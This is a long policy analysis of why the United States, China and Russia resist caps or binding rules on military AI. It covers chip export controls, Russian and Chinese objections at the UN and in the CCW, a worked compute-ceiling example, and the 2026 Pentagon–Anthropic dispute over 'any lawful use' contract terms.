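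A government that restricts a rival's access to chips can still refuse a cap on itself. If AI is a foundation of national power, a competitive government would deny it to rivals and keep it at home. The chip controls therefore weaken the claim that a cap would be unworkable, but not the claim that it would be unacceptable. They also show how hard it is to enforce a limit against an unwilling state. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. After four years of controls, most American estimates put Chinese developers a year or less behind American ones, though nobody knows how close they would be without the controls.

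Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries. He promised countermeasures but did not name any. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

A Chinese official could easily see a cap on training compute as an extension of US export controls, since it would restrict the same chips for the same stated reason of security, and inspectors would count them. The important difference is that a joint cap would limit American companies too, while the export rules limit only their sales. But the official would have reason to doubt that an American promise would last. Since October 2022 Washington has imposed controls, extended them, planned a worldwide system, abandoned it, relaxed the terms for China and then tightened them again. The Treasury and the National Security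 Council wrote the last change, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of holding back stricter controls.

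## The charge that limits would favor a rival

American officials mostly object to limits on AI because they fear losing a lead. Russian and Chinese officials object that Western governments would write the rules and judge who had broken them, and that limits would make a rival's temporary lead in military AI permanent.

No government has publicly proposed a cap to Russia or China, so the two countries have made this charge mainly against voluntary declarations and rules on use. The charge would be true only if a rule held back the countries that are behind more than the ones ahead, or if the countries ahead decided who was complying.

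### Russia's stated reasons

Russia made the charge most plainly in a June 2026 paper for the UN's informal exchange on military AI. The Russian Federation (2026) wrote that the concept of "responsible" military AI serves to "consolidate the leading positions of a certain group of countries", leaving them free to act while constraining technology in countries they consider undesirable. It asked who would decide whether a state was using AI responsibly, and by what criteria. It also called the REAIM summits destructive, on the grounds that a small group of states agrees on standards there and presents them to everyone else as finished. Russia has some grounds for this complaint, since the Dutch hosts did not invite it to the first summit.

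Russia added that other states shared its view, citing a paragraph of the UN secretary-general's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). But that report summarizes submissions from governments, including Russia's, so the paragraph may partly repeat Russia's own opinion.

Russia also argues that existing law is enough, whoever writes the new rules, because international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. In its 2025 reply to the secretary-general, it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. A year earlier it had pointed to Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which states must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. But Article 36 does not prescribe a method or oblige states to share their findings, and Russia opposed a common procedure.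 According to *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank that largely defends Moscow's position, the vast majority of states have no review procedure.

Governments have banned particular weapons even though general humanitarian law already covered them. The CCW's fourth protocol, adopted in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it. According to the PIR Center chapter, a new treaty is justified only if there is clear evidence that a weapon can never be used lawfully, for instance because it causes unnecessary suffering. Blinding lasers arguably meet that test, but a drone that attacks tanks in an empty desert does not. Russia's reason is therefore a fair objection to banning every autonomous weapon, but a weaker one to the ICRC's proposal,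 which would restrict most of them and ban only some. It does not apply to a training cap, because humanitarian law does not limit how large a model an army may train.

Russia also argues that AI is neutral, so talks should deal with its uses and not the technology itself. It does not want governments to sort weapons into "bad" and "good" according to their political preferences. It thinks AI can make war more lawful by reducing errors that come from an operator's mental state or "moral, religious, ethical attitudes", though such attitudes can also lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order.

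The claim that AI is neutral is the reason most relevant to caps, because a cap limits the technology regardless of its use. In June 2026 the Russian Federation called restrictions that impede "legitimate innovation and technological progress" unacceptable. It has therefore rejected caps in principle, although no one has yet offered it one.

Definitions are another obstacle. Russia calls discussion of bans premature until states agree on what AI and autonomous weapons are. It has made proposals on the subject since at least 2018, when it submitted *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* to the Geneva talks. It wants a definition that anticipates future weapons, that scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists all accept, and that nobody could read as limiting technological progress. A definition written for a ban would have trouble meeting the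 last condition. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia can also block any definition and then cite the lack of one. Negotiators can settle definitions during the talks, as the governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 did.

Finally, Russia insists that each state decide its own form of human control. It accepts that people remain responsible for the use of force and that a human operator or an "upper-level control system" must be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. But it rejects "meaningful human control", a phrase many treaty supporters use. The PIR Center chapter explains that deciding how much control is meaningful requires a value judgment, which states could bend to their own interests.

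The worry is reasonable, but Russia's alternative is even looser. Russia accepts limits on the types of target and the area and duration of an attack as methods of control, and these would restrain a weapon. But it also accepts quality control during production and the disposal of components, so an army could count a factory's inspection of a drone's parts as human control over the drone. Russia lists greater reliability first, although in the same paper it dismisses "reliability" as too subjective for international talks.

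### The defense ministry's concept and the drones in Ukraine

Diplomats present these papers, so the papers are better evidence of Russian foreign policy than of the generals' reasoning. The closest thing to a public statement from the generals is the defense ministry's concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The ministry unveiled it in July 2022, and Russia presented it at the United Nations in March 2023, according to European Security & Defence's *The State of Autonomy, AI & Robotics for Russia’s Ground Vehicles* (2023). The ministry had not explained publicly how it would move from today's warfare to combat in which humans play a shrinking part and eventually none.

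In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at a Cambridge University forum, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability. The PIR Center chapter cites it for Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2024 Russia defined such a weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned system, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The table compares that definition with the ICRC's, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

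| Weapon | Autonomous for the ICRC? | Autonomous for Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers through a fiber-optic cable | No | No |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen, even after jamming cuts the radio link | Probably not | No |
| Flying bomb that searches an area and picks its own target | Yes | No, because it is ordnance |
| Reusable robot that patrols and fires by itself, with an operator who can switch it off | Yes | Probably not, because an operator is involved |

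Russia already uses the first kind in Ukraine. Its forces also use machine vision to help drones navigate and recognize targets, though the Lieber Institute essay concludes that a human commander still makes the final decision to attack. The next technical step would be to let the software choose the target. A treaty based on the ICRC's definition could forbid or restrict that step, but one based on Russia's would not.

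Russia has an obvious military motive for making its weapons more autonomous. A drone that needs a radio link fails when the enemy jams the link, and a cable limits how far a drone can fly. In December 2022 Vladimir Putin said recent experience had shown that the most efficient weapons work quickly and almost automatically, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reported that the Kremlin also plans to use AI widely in its armaments program for 2027 to 2036. If this motive explains Russia's resistance, Moscow would object even to a fair treaty.

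The war also provides evidence about Russia's claim that AI makes attacks more lawful. Mako reports in the Lieber Institute essay that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, more than double the casualties of 2024. Russian pilots have deliberately hunted civilians with cable-guided drones that they fully controlled. Mako concludes that AI-assisted weapons have weakened compliance with the law. Because people chose those targets, the evidence undermines Russia's assurance that its forces strictly obey the law more than it shows that autonomy adds to the harm. It is also a warning to treaty supporters that human control alone does not make an attack lawful.

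### Russia's dependence on foreign chips

Sanctions may give Russia another motive to reject caps. At the defense ministry's 2022 arms forum, the organizers described domestic software and hardware as the only route to wide use of AI under Western pressure, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Congress Strategic Leadership and Artificial Intelligence Technologies starts at Army 2022* (2022). The Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* says sanctions on Russia's technology industry could thwart its ambitions, and links them to Putin's call for "technological sovereignty". Russia has kept pursuing military AI despite what RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling* calls several major hurdles.

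A plausible inference is that Moscow resists international rules partly because it expects them to become another way of denying it technology. In June 2026 Russia warned against "discriminatory export control mechanisms" and asked for equal access to AI for all states, especially those of the Global South, both positions that would suit a country short of chips.

Russia's shortage of chips might lead it to favor a cap but oppose the inspections needed to verify it. A cap would restrict its better-equipped rivals first, but inspectors who tracked every chip from the factory to a registered data center would also close the indirect routes Russian buyers use to evade sanctions.

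### Jin Liang's explanation of China's refusal

After China declined to endorse the REAIM declaration in February 2026, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang published an explanation, which Geopolitechs summarized in English. He thought the declaration's principles, such as "responsible use", were too vague, and that it did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI early. In his view, the declaration could therefore entrench Western technological "hegemony" and leave developing countries less room to act independently. He argued that China was catching up quickly and needed to keep its freedom to research, develop and deploy military AI.

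Jin attributed two further worries to both China and the United States. The first was that rivals might sign and then cheat, or "free-ride" on others' restraint, and that inspectors would struggle to catch them because military AI is so secret. The second was that the technology changes much faster than diplomats can write rules. Both governments therefore saw little value in signing an incomplete declaration without practical force.

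Jin also wrote that Washington refused because it feared international rules would slow its development and erode its lead. This fits poorly with his explanation for China, since it is hard to see how rules that eroded the American lead would also entrench Western dominance. A biased rule could entrench that dominance and an even-handed one could erode the lead, but Jin did not identify any provision of the declaration that would do either. A declaration without practical force would also hardly take away the room China needs.

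Beijing Daily belongs to the city's Communist Party committee, and its commentaries do not commit the government as an official text would. But Jin's article directly addresses the refusal to sign, while the foreign ministry's account of the summit, as Geopolitechs translated it, gives no reason for it.

### The official Chinese position

The most authoritative text to compare with Jin's is the State Council Information Office's white paper of 27 November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which gives the official position of China's cabinet. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) described it as the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but found that it explained little about why China was expanding its arsenal. An official text can reliably show what a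 government will defend in public and still omit its reasons.

| Jin's reason | Closest official position |
|---|---|
| "Responsible use" is too vague | China itself asks all states to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI |
| The framework entrenches Western hegemony | Blocs of countries write "discriminatory and exclusive rules", which cannot replace universal ones |
| China needs room for independent development | China will modernize its forces according to its own security needs |
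| Rivals might free-ride | None in the white paper's passage on military AI |

China's official position supports Jin most clearly on hegemony. The State Council Information Office wrote that the rules of such blocs must not become an excuse for "sanctioning and suppressing other nations" and opposed "deliberately created" barriers to science and technology. It also complained that "a certain country", plainly the United States, had left treaties on missile defense and intermediate-range missiles.

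Jin's weakest reason is vagueness. Chinese officials use much the same vocabulary, and in 2023 China endorsed the first REAIM document, which was also about responsible use.

China has accepted intrusive rules where it considers them universal. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office. China also supports a binding treaty with inspections for biological weapons, the kind of protocol the United States rejected in 2001. This record suggests that Beijing's complaint about blocs is more than an excuse for refusing all limits. But chemical and biological weapons matter far less to the PLA's plans than AI does, so China gives up much less by accepting limits on them.

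### A leader, a follower and a ceiling

A cap could favor the leading country, depending on how negotiators wrote it. Suppose the leader's largest model took 100 units of computation to train and the follower's took 50. Each year the leader doubles the size of its largest run and the follower triples its own, which matches Jin's picture of China catching up. The table shows the largest new model each country could train after three years, using these invented figures.

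| Rule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 800 | 1,350 |
| Each country stays at its present level | 100 | 50 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Common ceiling of 25 | 25 | 25 |

If each country has to stay at its present level, the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the agreement lasts. Without a cap, the follower would overtake the leader after about 20 months. The Chinese and Russian charge is fair against such a freeze.

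A common ceiling of 100 restricts only the leader for nearly eight months, until the follower catches up, so the leader could reasonably complain that the rule favors its rival.

A ceiling of 25 restricts both at once and, if each may keep its old models, leaves the leader ahead only briefly. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, a new model of 25 units would match the leader's old model of 100 after

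log 4 ÷ log 3 = 1.26 years,

or about 15 months, and both countries could train it, provided that they had the same methods.

Whether a common ceiling harms the follower also depends on what would have happened without it. A follower that would have tripled the size of its runs every year loses its chance to overtake the leader. One that would only have doubled it, like the leader, would have stayed at half the leader's size, so a ceiling of 100 units would bring it equality. A third country that starts at 2 units and doubles every year would take more than five years to reach the ceiling, long after its larger rivals had stopped growing. Russia is probably closest to this third country, so it has the weakest grounds for saying that a common ceiling would favor its rivals.

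Russia has a better case against the institutions that would run a cap, because under the MIRI draft it would have to obey rules that its two strongest competitors would interpret.

China might seek terms on AI similar to those it seeks on nuclear weapons. The State Council Information Office wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first, and the other nuclear powers to join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Applied to AI, this principle would require the leader to reduce its capability toward the follower's level before the follower accepted any limit. Beijing has not made that demand about AI, and Washington would almost certainly refuse it.

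### Rules that set no ceiling

None of the instruments that Russia and China have faced would have produced the unequal freeze shown in the table. The 2026 REAIM declaration asked for practices, such as risk assessment and training, that an army with weaker AI can also adopt.

Rules that don't cap capability could still favor the leader. Testing a weapon thoroughly takes money, engineers and test ranges, which rich armed forces already have. A voluntary standard might later become binding. Western governments might call a state that failed the standard irresponsible and use that to justify sanctions. The possibility of sanctions is the strongest argument for the charge, because Washington already restricts Chinese companies' access to chips on security grounds. But Washington does not need a declaration to impose such restrictions, and it declined to endorse the 2026 one.

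Russia objects to narrow summits, but every member state can take part in the UN General Assembly, and in 2024 Russia voted there against a resolution that called only for discussion of military AI. The fear of imposed rules doesn't fit the CCW either, which Russia calls the best forum because it decides by consensus and takes defense interests into account. Russia could have vetoed any treaty that came out of the CCW talks in Geneva, but in November 2026 it refused even the word "negotiate". A fear that others will write the rules explains that refusal poorly, because negotiating would have let Russia help write them.

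Russia and China have proposed rules in other fields. They submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. With other states, they proposed an international code of conduct for information security in 2011 and again in 2015, according to the State Council Information Office. The United States led in space and in cyber operations at the time, so it had a good deal to lose from limits there. Russia has since called talks on "rules of behaviour" for autonomous weapons premature. Governments, including Washington, tend to favor rules where a rival is strong and they are not.

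### The states without advanced military AI

Many poorer countries have led the campaign for a treaty, which is evidence against the charge that new rules are a Western device for holding back the rest of the world. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the fourteen sponsors of a draft protocol on autonomous weapons. Nine are Latin American, and the others are Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. None is a leading military AI power, and Kazakhstan belongs to Russia's military alliance. The United States, supposedly the main beneficiary, opposed binding rules in Geneva.

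Supporters of a treaty reply that a world without rules would be more unequal than one with them. The PIR Center chapter, though critical of their position, describes their fear of a gap between "technological haves and have-nots". A few states would have autonomous weapons, others would feel compelled to acquire them, and those that could not would face attackers who risked few of their own soldiers, which might make wars easier to start. Supporters also worry that the weapons would spread to armed groups.

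These governments have their own interests. A country with no autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them, so its vote is weaker evidence about a ban's drawbacks than a vote by China or the United States would be. Support from a large majority doesn't prove that a rule is well written, but it counts against the claim that the rule exists to protect the leaders, because the countries that want it most are the furthest behind.

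The consensus rule also gives states in Geneva less equal power than it appears to. Any party can veto, but a veto mainly helps states that are content with the present lack of rules, including those building the weapons. According to Løvold, Pakistan told the conference in November that a single decision would make or break the convention's credibility. After the talks produced no commitment to a binding text, he wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to look elsewhere.

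Russia would not sign a treaty made elsewhere, and the other major military powers would probably not sign it either, so the treaty would bind mostly states that have no such weapons. Russia has offered the Global South equal access to AI technology. That offer is compatible with a treaty, since the government of Sierra Leone or the Philippines could want both AI for its hospitals and a ban on weapons that select people to kill.

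## Reasons inferred from conduct

Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow say they refuse limits on military AI because rivals would cheat or pull ahead, or because other states would write the rules. A government can believe such a reason and still act mainly on one it would rather not mention, such as protecting a budget. Outsiders can look for the unmentioned reason by checking whether the stated one explains what the government did.

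### Removing the stated reason

One way to test a government's stated reason for rejecting caps on its AI capability is to find a case where that reason cannot apply and see whether the government still refuses. If it does, it probably has another reason, like a man who says he won't lend his car because the brakes are bad but still refuses after repairing them.

Distrust of rivals' compliance explains US and Chinese conduct poorly. Both countries declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM declaration, which was non-binding and so gave rivals nothing to violate. Nine months later, by Scott Bessent's account, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions, although neither can check what the other does. A government that refused limits only because it feared cheating would have had little reason to reject the declaration and good reason to reject the Shenzhen understanding.

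However, the car owner might have bad brakes and also dislike lending things. He would still refuse to lend the car after the brakes were repaired, but he would have been telling the truth about them. The test can therefore reveal a second reason without showing that the first was false. Some distrust may also remain even when a commitment isn't binding. An American official might expect newspapers and Congress to hold the Pentagon to a voluntary promise, while nobody in China could hold the PLA to the same one. That would explain why the United States refused to endorse the declaration, but not why China did.

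Another possible reason is that governments want freedom of action, so that they can decide case by case without anyone's consent. This explains why a government would accept a vague understanding, but it only partly explains the REAIM refusals, because the declaration would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon's quarrel with one of its own suppliers is better evidence of how much it values its freedom of action.

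### The "any lawful use" clause

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat those two limits as a security risk. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That autumn, while discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses".

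On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general rule. In a Department of War memorandum, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Three days later he said in a speech that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that the new terms could conflict with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI.

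A supplier that signs the clause can no longer prohibit the use of its model to guide a weapon. Only the law and the department's own policies then limit how the department uses the model, and the department can rewrite its policies without asking Congress.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which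 lets the government compel companies to supply what defense requires.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he made formal on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove the products from military systems and defense work. Her order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish removing the products by 1 September, according to Taiwan's TechNews in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

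### The arguments on each side

Pentagon officials said they had no need to write down the two limits because the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and internal policy already restricted fully autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News (*Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic called the offer inadequate, saying it came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the guardrails.

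Officials also objected to a company having any say in operations. In *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, Manson and Eastland quoted a defense official who refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael wrote that he didn't want to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a drone swarm, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to phone them for an exception to either limit.

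If that account is right, the worry was practical. Drones flying at 50 meters a second cover 15 kilometers in five minutes, which is too little time to reach an executive and explain the situation. But such drones carry no people, so a ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably would not cover shooting them down. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

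The America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the administration, made a more general version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argued that a supplier who can withhold, alter or set conditions on access to critical technology creates an operational risk even without any wish to sabotage the technology. The same is true of every supplier of software that the department does not own, so the argument supports having several suppliers at least as well as it supports expelling one.

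### The sabotage reason and the two rulings

In the memorandum that formally justified the designation, Michael gave a different reason, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, repeated the worry in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

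The department's conduct does not fit this reason well. Hegseth had threatened days earlier to force the company to supply the same product. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." American forces kept using Claude against Iran. By August the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings its users cannot see. Anthropic had also shown by then that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

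Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which came to opposite conclusions.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 27 August | 25 September |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers besides sabotage | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
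| Court's view of the department's motive | To punish public criticism | To end a contract dispute |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the company had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, regardless of its motives. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that, on this reading, the government could blacklist any company able to update its own software or cut off a customer who hasn't paid. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*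 (2026).

In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts disagreed about the department's motive, but neither relied on a finding that Anthropic meant to sabotage anything. The appeals court said the department acted because the company would not accept the contract term, as the anonymous defense official had said in March. Unusually, officials in this case said openly that they wanted freedom of action. Analysts are making an inference only when they extend that motive to treaties.

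### From a supplier's terms to a treaty cap

The dispute over Anthropic's terms was about how the department could use a model, and nobody proposed to limit the model's capability. A cap would leave commanders free to use any permitted model as they like, without calling anyone for approval. A department that cared only about freedom of use should therefore object less to a cap than it did to Anthropic's terms.

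The objection that a private company set the limits wouldn't apply to a treaty. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) criticizes the company's limits as undemocratic and brittle because a firm wrote them, and calls for public law instead. A treaty that a president signs and the Senate approves is public law. It can also restrain China in return for restraining the United States, which Anthropic's terms could not do. The Pentagon's refusal of those terms is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a limit that also bound the PLA.

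The dispute is better evidence of how defense officials view promises. The department said it was not pursuing two uses, but it would not rule them out in terms that satisfied Anthropic. Michael told CBS News that the military would never give a company a written promise that left it unable to defend itself. Officials who think this way value keeping an option even when they have no plan to use it, and a cap would close many options that nobody can yet describe. They would presumably find it even harder to make such a promise to Beijing.

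The dispute also suggests that the Pentagon does not put staying ahead above everything else. Hegseth had ordered the newest models into use within 30 days of release, yet he expelled the one that many of his staff rated highest. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted an IT contractor who called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. A software executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, former officials including ex-CIA director Leon Panetta urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

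So the department accepted some loss of capability in order to keep its freedom of action. But it expected the loss to be small and temporary, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were selling similar models, and the NSA kept experimental access to Anthropic's Mythos. A cap, by contrast, would prevent every supplier from providing the next level of capability.

Personal and partisan hostility may also have mattered more than principle. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, though Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. If Altman's description was accurate, the department could accept roughly these limits from a supplier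 it liked better, and the dispute is weaker evidence of how it views limits in general.

### Secrecy

Even without inspectors, a cap would require states to declare large training runs. Besides the risk that inspections would help an enemy choose targets, a ministry may object to the declarations themselves, even if it does not plan to cheat. An enemy who learns that a ministry has trained a model to find flaws in naval software will start repairing its own. A ministry may also want to hide how little it has achieved, because a rival who overestimates the ministry's AI will be more cautious.

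The Pentagon guards its use of AI closely. Hegseth also ordered officials to speed up the projects in his memorandum's classified annex. Anthropic cannot see what the department's staff ask Claude, or read the risk scores that a monitoring tool in the government version records.

But these secrets concern the use of models. American companies train the frontier models that the Pentagon uses, but they train them mostly for sale to the public and often announce the results. Beijing would learn little from a declaration that Anthropic or OpenAI had completed a large training run. Secrecy becomes a serious objection when a ministry trains its own model on classified material, as in the example of the intelligence archive.

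The Soviet Union and the United States also kept their nuclear forces extremely secret, yet they agreed to disclose a good deal about them. Under New START, each side could inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces up to 18 times a year until Russia suspended its participation. Secrecy seems to make an agreement harder to reach but not impossible. It also doesn't explain refusals to endorse the 2026 REAIM declaration, which would not have obliged anyone to reveal a program.

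China and Russia are more secretive than the United States, which makes the motive more plausible there but harder to confirm. When a government is secretive in general, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding its AI capability for a special reason or out of habit.

### Budgets and careers

Officials who run a program tend to defend it, because their staff, rank and influence depend on it. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first with a separate section for autonomy, which totaled $13.4 billion. Hegseth also tied future funding mainly to how much people use an AI system and how much it helps their missions. Under a companion memorandum, each manager of a group of weapons programs must reserve money for rapid upgrades from the fiscal 2028 budget onward, according to Holland & Knight. These managers therefore have a personal reason to want better models every year.

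The sums, however, make this a weak explanation for refusing a cap. The $13.4 billion was about 1.4 percent of the $961.6 billion the department requested, and about $9.4 billion of it was for flying drones. A cap on training would affect almost none of those drones. It might help their makers, since the department could buy more aircraft with money it could not spend on larger models.

Officials' careers depend on obedience at least as much as on programs. Military Times quoted an official who thought removing Claude was wasteful but said staff were complying with the order because "no one wants to end their career over this". If Hegseth ordered a cap, most staff would probably comply for the same reason. Career interests therefore help to explain why few officials publicly question the department's policy, but not why its leaders chose it.

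China publishes a total defense budget but no figure for AI. In 2021, CSET estimated from public contracts that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, under 1 percent of the official budget. The estimate left out secret contracts and is now old. Russia classifies much of its military spending and publishes no total for AI. In 2022 its defense ministry created a department to develop AI, whose officers presumably want it to grow.

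Chinese officers also have a career reason to support military AI. Xi has made intelligentization a goal for the whole force, and he has been removing senior commanders. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. An officer who published doubts about one of Xi's priorities during these removals would be taking a risk, so articles by Chinese officers supporting intelligentization may exaggerate their agreement with it.

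### Contractors' and laboratories' revenue

Companies that sell AI to armed forces earn more if no treaty limits military AI. According to Military Times, the software company Palantir has contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion for Maven, a system that helps intelligence staff analyze data and select targets. Palantir warned Washington about Chinese AI while seeking Pentagon work. An analyst could infer that the company's interests helped shape the Pentagon's view of the AI race.

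The leading laboratories, though, depend very little on the Pentagon. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in March, when the ban began, and reportedly at more than $900 billion by September, when the appeals court upheld it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed limits on themselves. Such limits might protect the two companies from newcomers, but are hard to explain as attempts to protect military sales.

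Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the department, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees. Contractors can influence the government customers they depend on, but the Pentagon imposed the "any lawful use" clause against the wishes of at least part of its supply chain.

No public evidence connects defense companies' profits to the positions that Chinese or Russian diplomats take. The established Chinese defense companies that lead in AI contracts presumably want those contracts to continue, and Russian drone makers are earning a great deal from the war in Ukraine, but a training cap would affect these businesses only slightly.

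### Prestige

Governments also want leading AI because it impresses other governments and their own citizens. Hegseth wrote of "Military AI Dominance", which goes beyond having enough AI to win. The PLA is aiming for "world-class" status by the centenary of the People's Republic, and Putin once linked leadership in AI to ruling the world. A leader who thinks this way would find a cap humiliating even if it did no military harm.

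Some of this appeared in the quarrel with Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth publicly complained that the company had tried to "strong-arm" the military, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Their anger partly subsided. Two days after the appeals ruling, Trump planned to have dinner with Amodei, AP (2026) reported.

Prestige is the hardest of these motives to test, because it can also favor an agreement. The Soviet Union gained standing in the 1970s by negotiating nuclear limits with the United States as an equal. The MIRI draft would give China the same recognition, with one of the two founding seats on the council that governs the cap, but would give Russia nothing comparable. If prestige guided all three governments, China should find such a cap more attractive than Russia would. Their behavior in Geneva fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Russia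 is at war and needs autonomous drones.

### What can be inferred about China and Russia

Conduct helps identify a motive only if it is more likely under one motive than under another. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the Pentagon expelled Anthropic because it feared sabotage or because it disliked the contract terms. Michael would have had perhaps a 5 percent chance of writing his email of 4 March in the first case, and perhaps a 50 percent chance in the second. The ratio is ten to one, so the analyst should be about 91 percent sure that the contract terms were the reason.

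The same analyst might wonder whether China abstained on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly to keep its freedom of action or to look responsible. If an abstention had a 60 percent chance under the first motive and a 50 percent chance under the second, it would raise the analyst's confidence in the first motive only from 50 to about 55 percent. These numbers are invented, but the abstention is weaker evidence of motive than the email, because governments design public votes and abstentions to suit several purposes, while the email was a private message that a lawsuit exposed.

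China and Russia produce hardly any evidence of the second kind. No Chinese company could obtain the PLA's internal memoranda by suing it over a contract, and a Chinese newspaper would probably not quote anonymous officers complaining about an order. If a Chinese laboratory had refused to let the PLA use its model for surveillance, outsiders might never hear of it, so the lack of a known case like Anthropic's is not evidence that every Chinese company is willing to allow such use.

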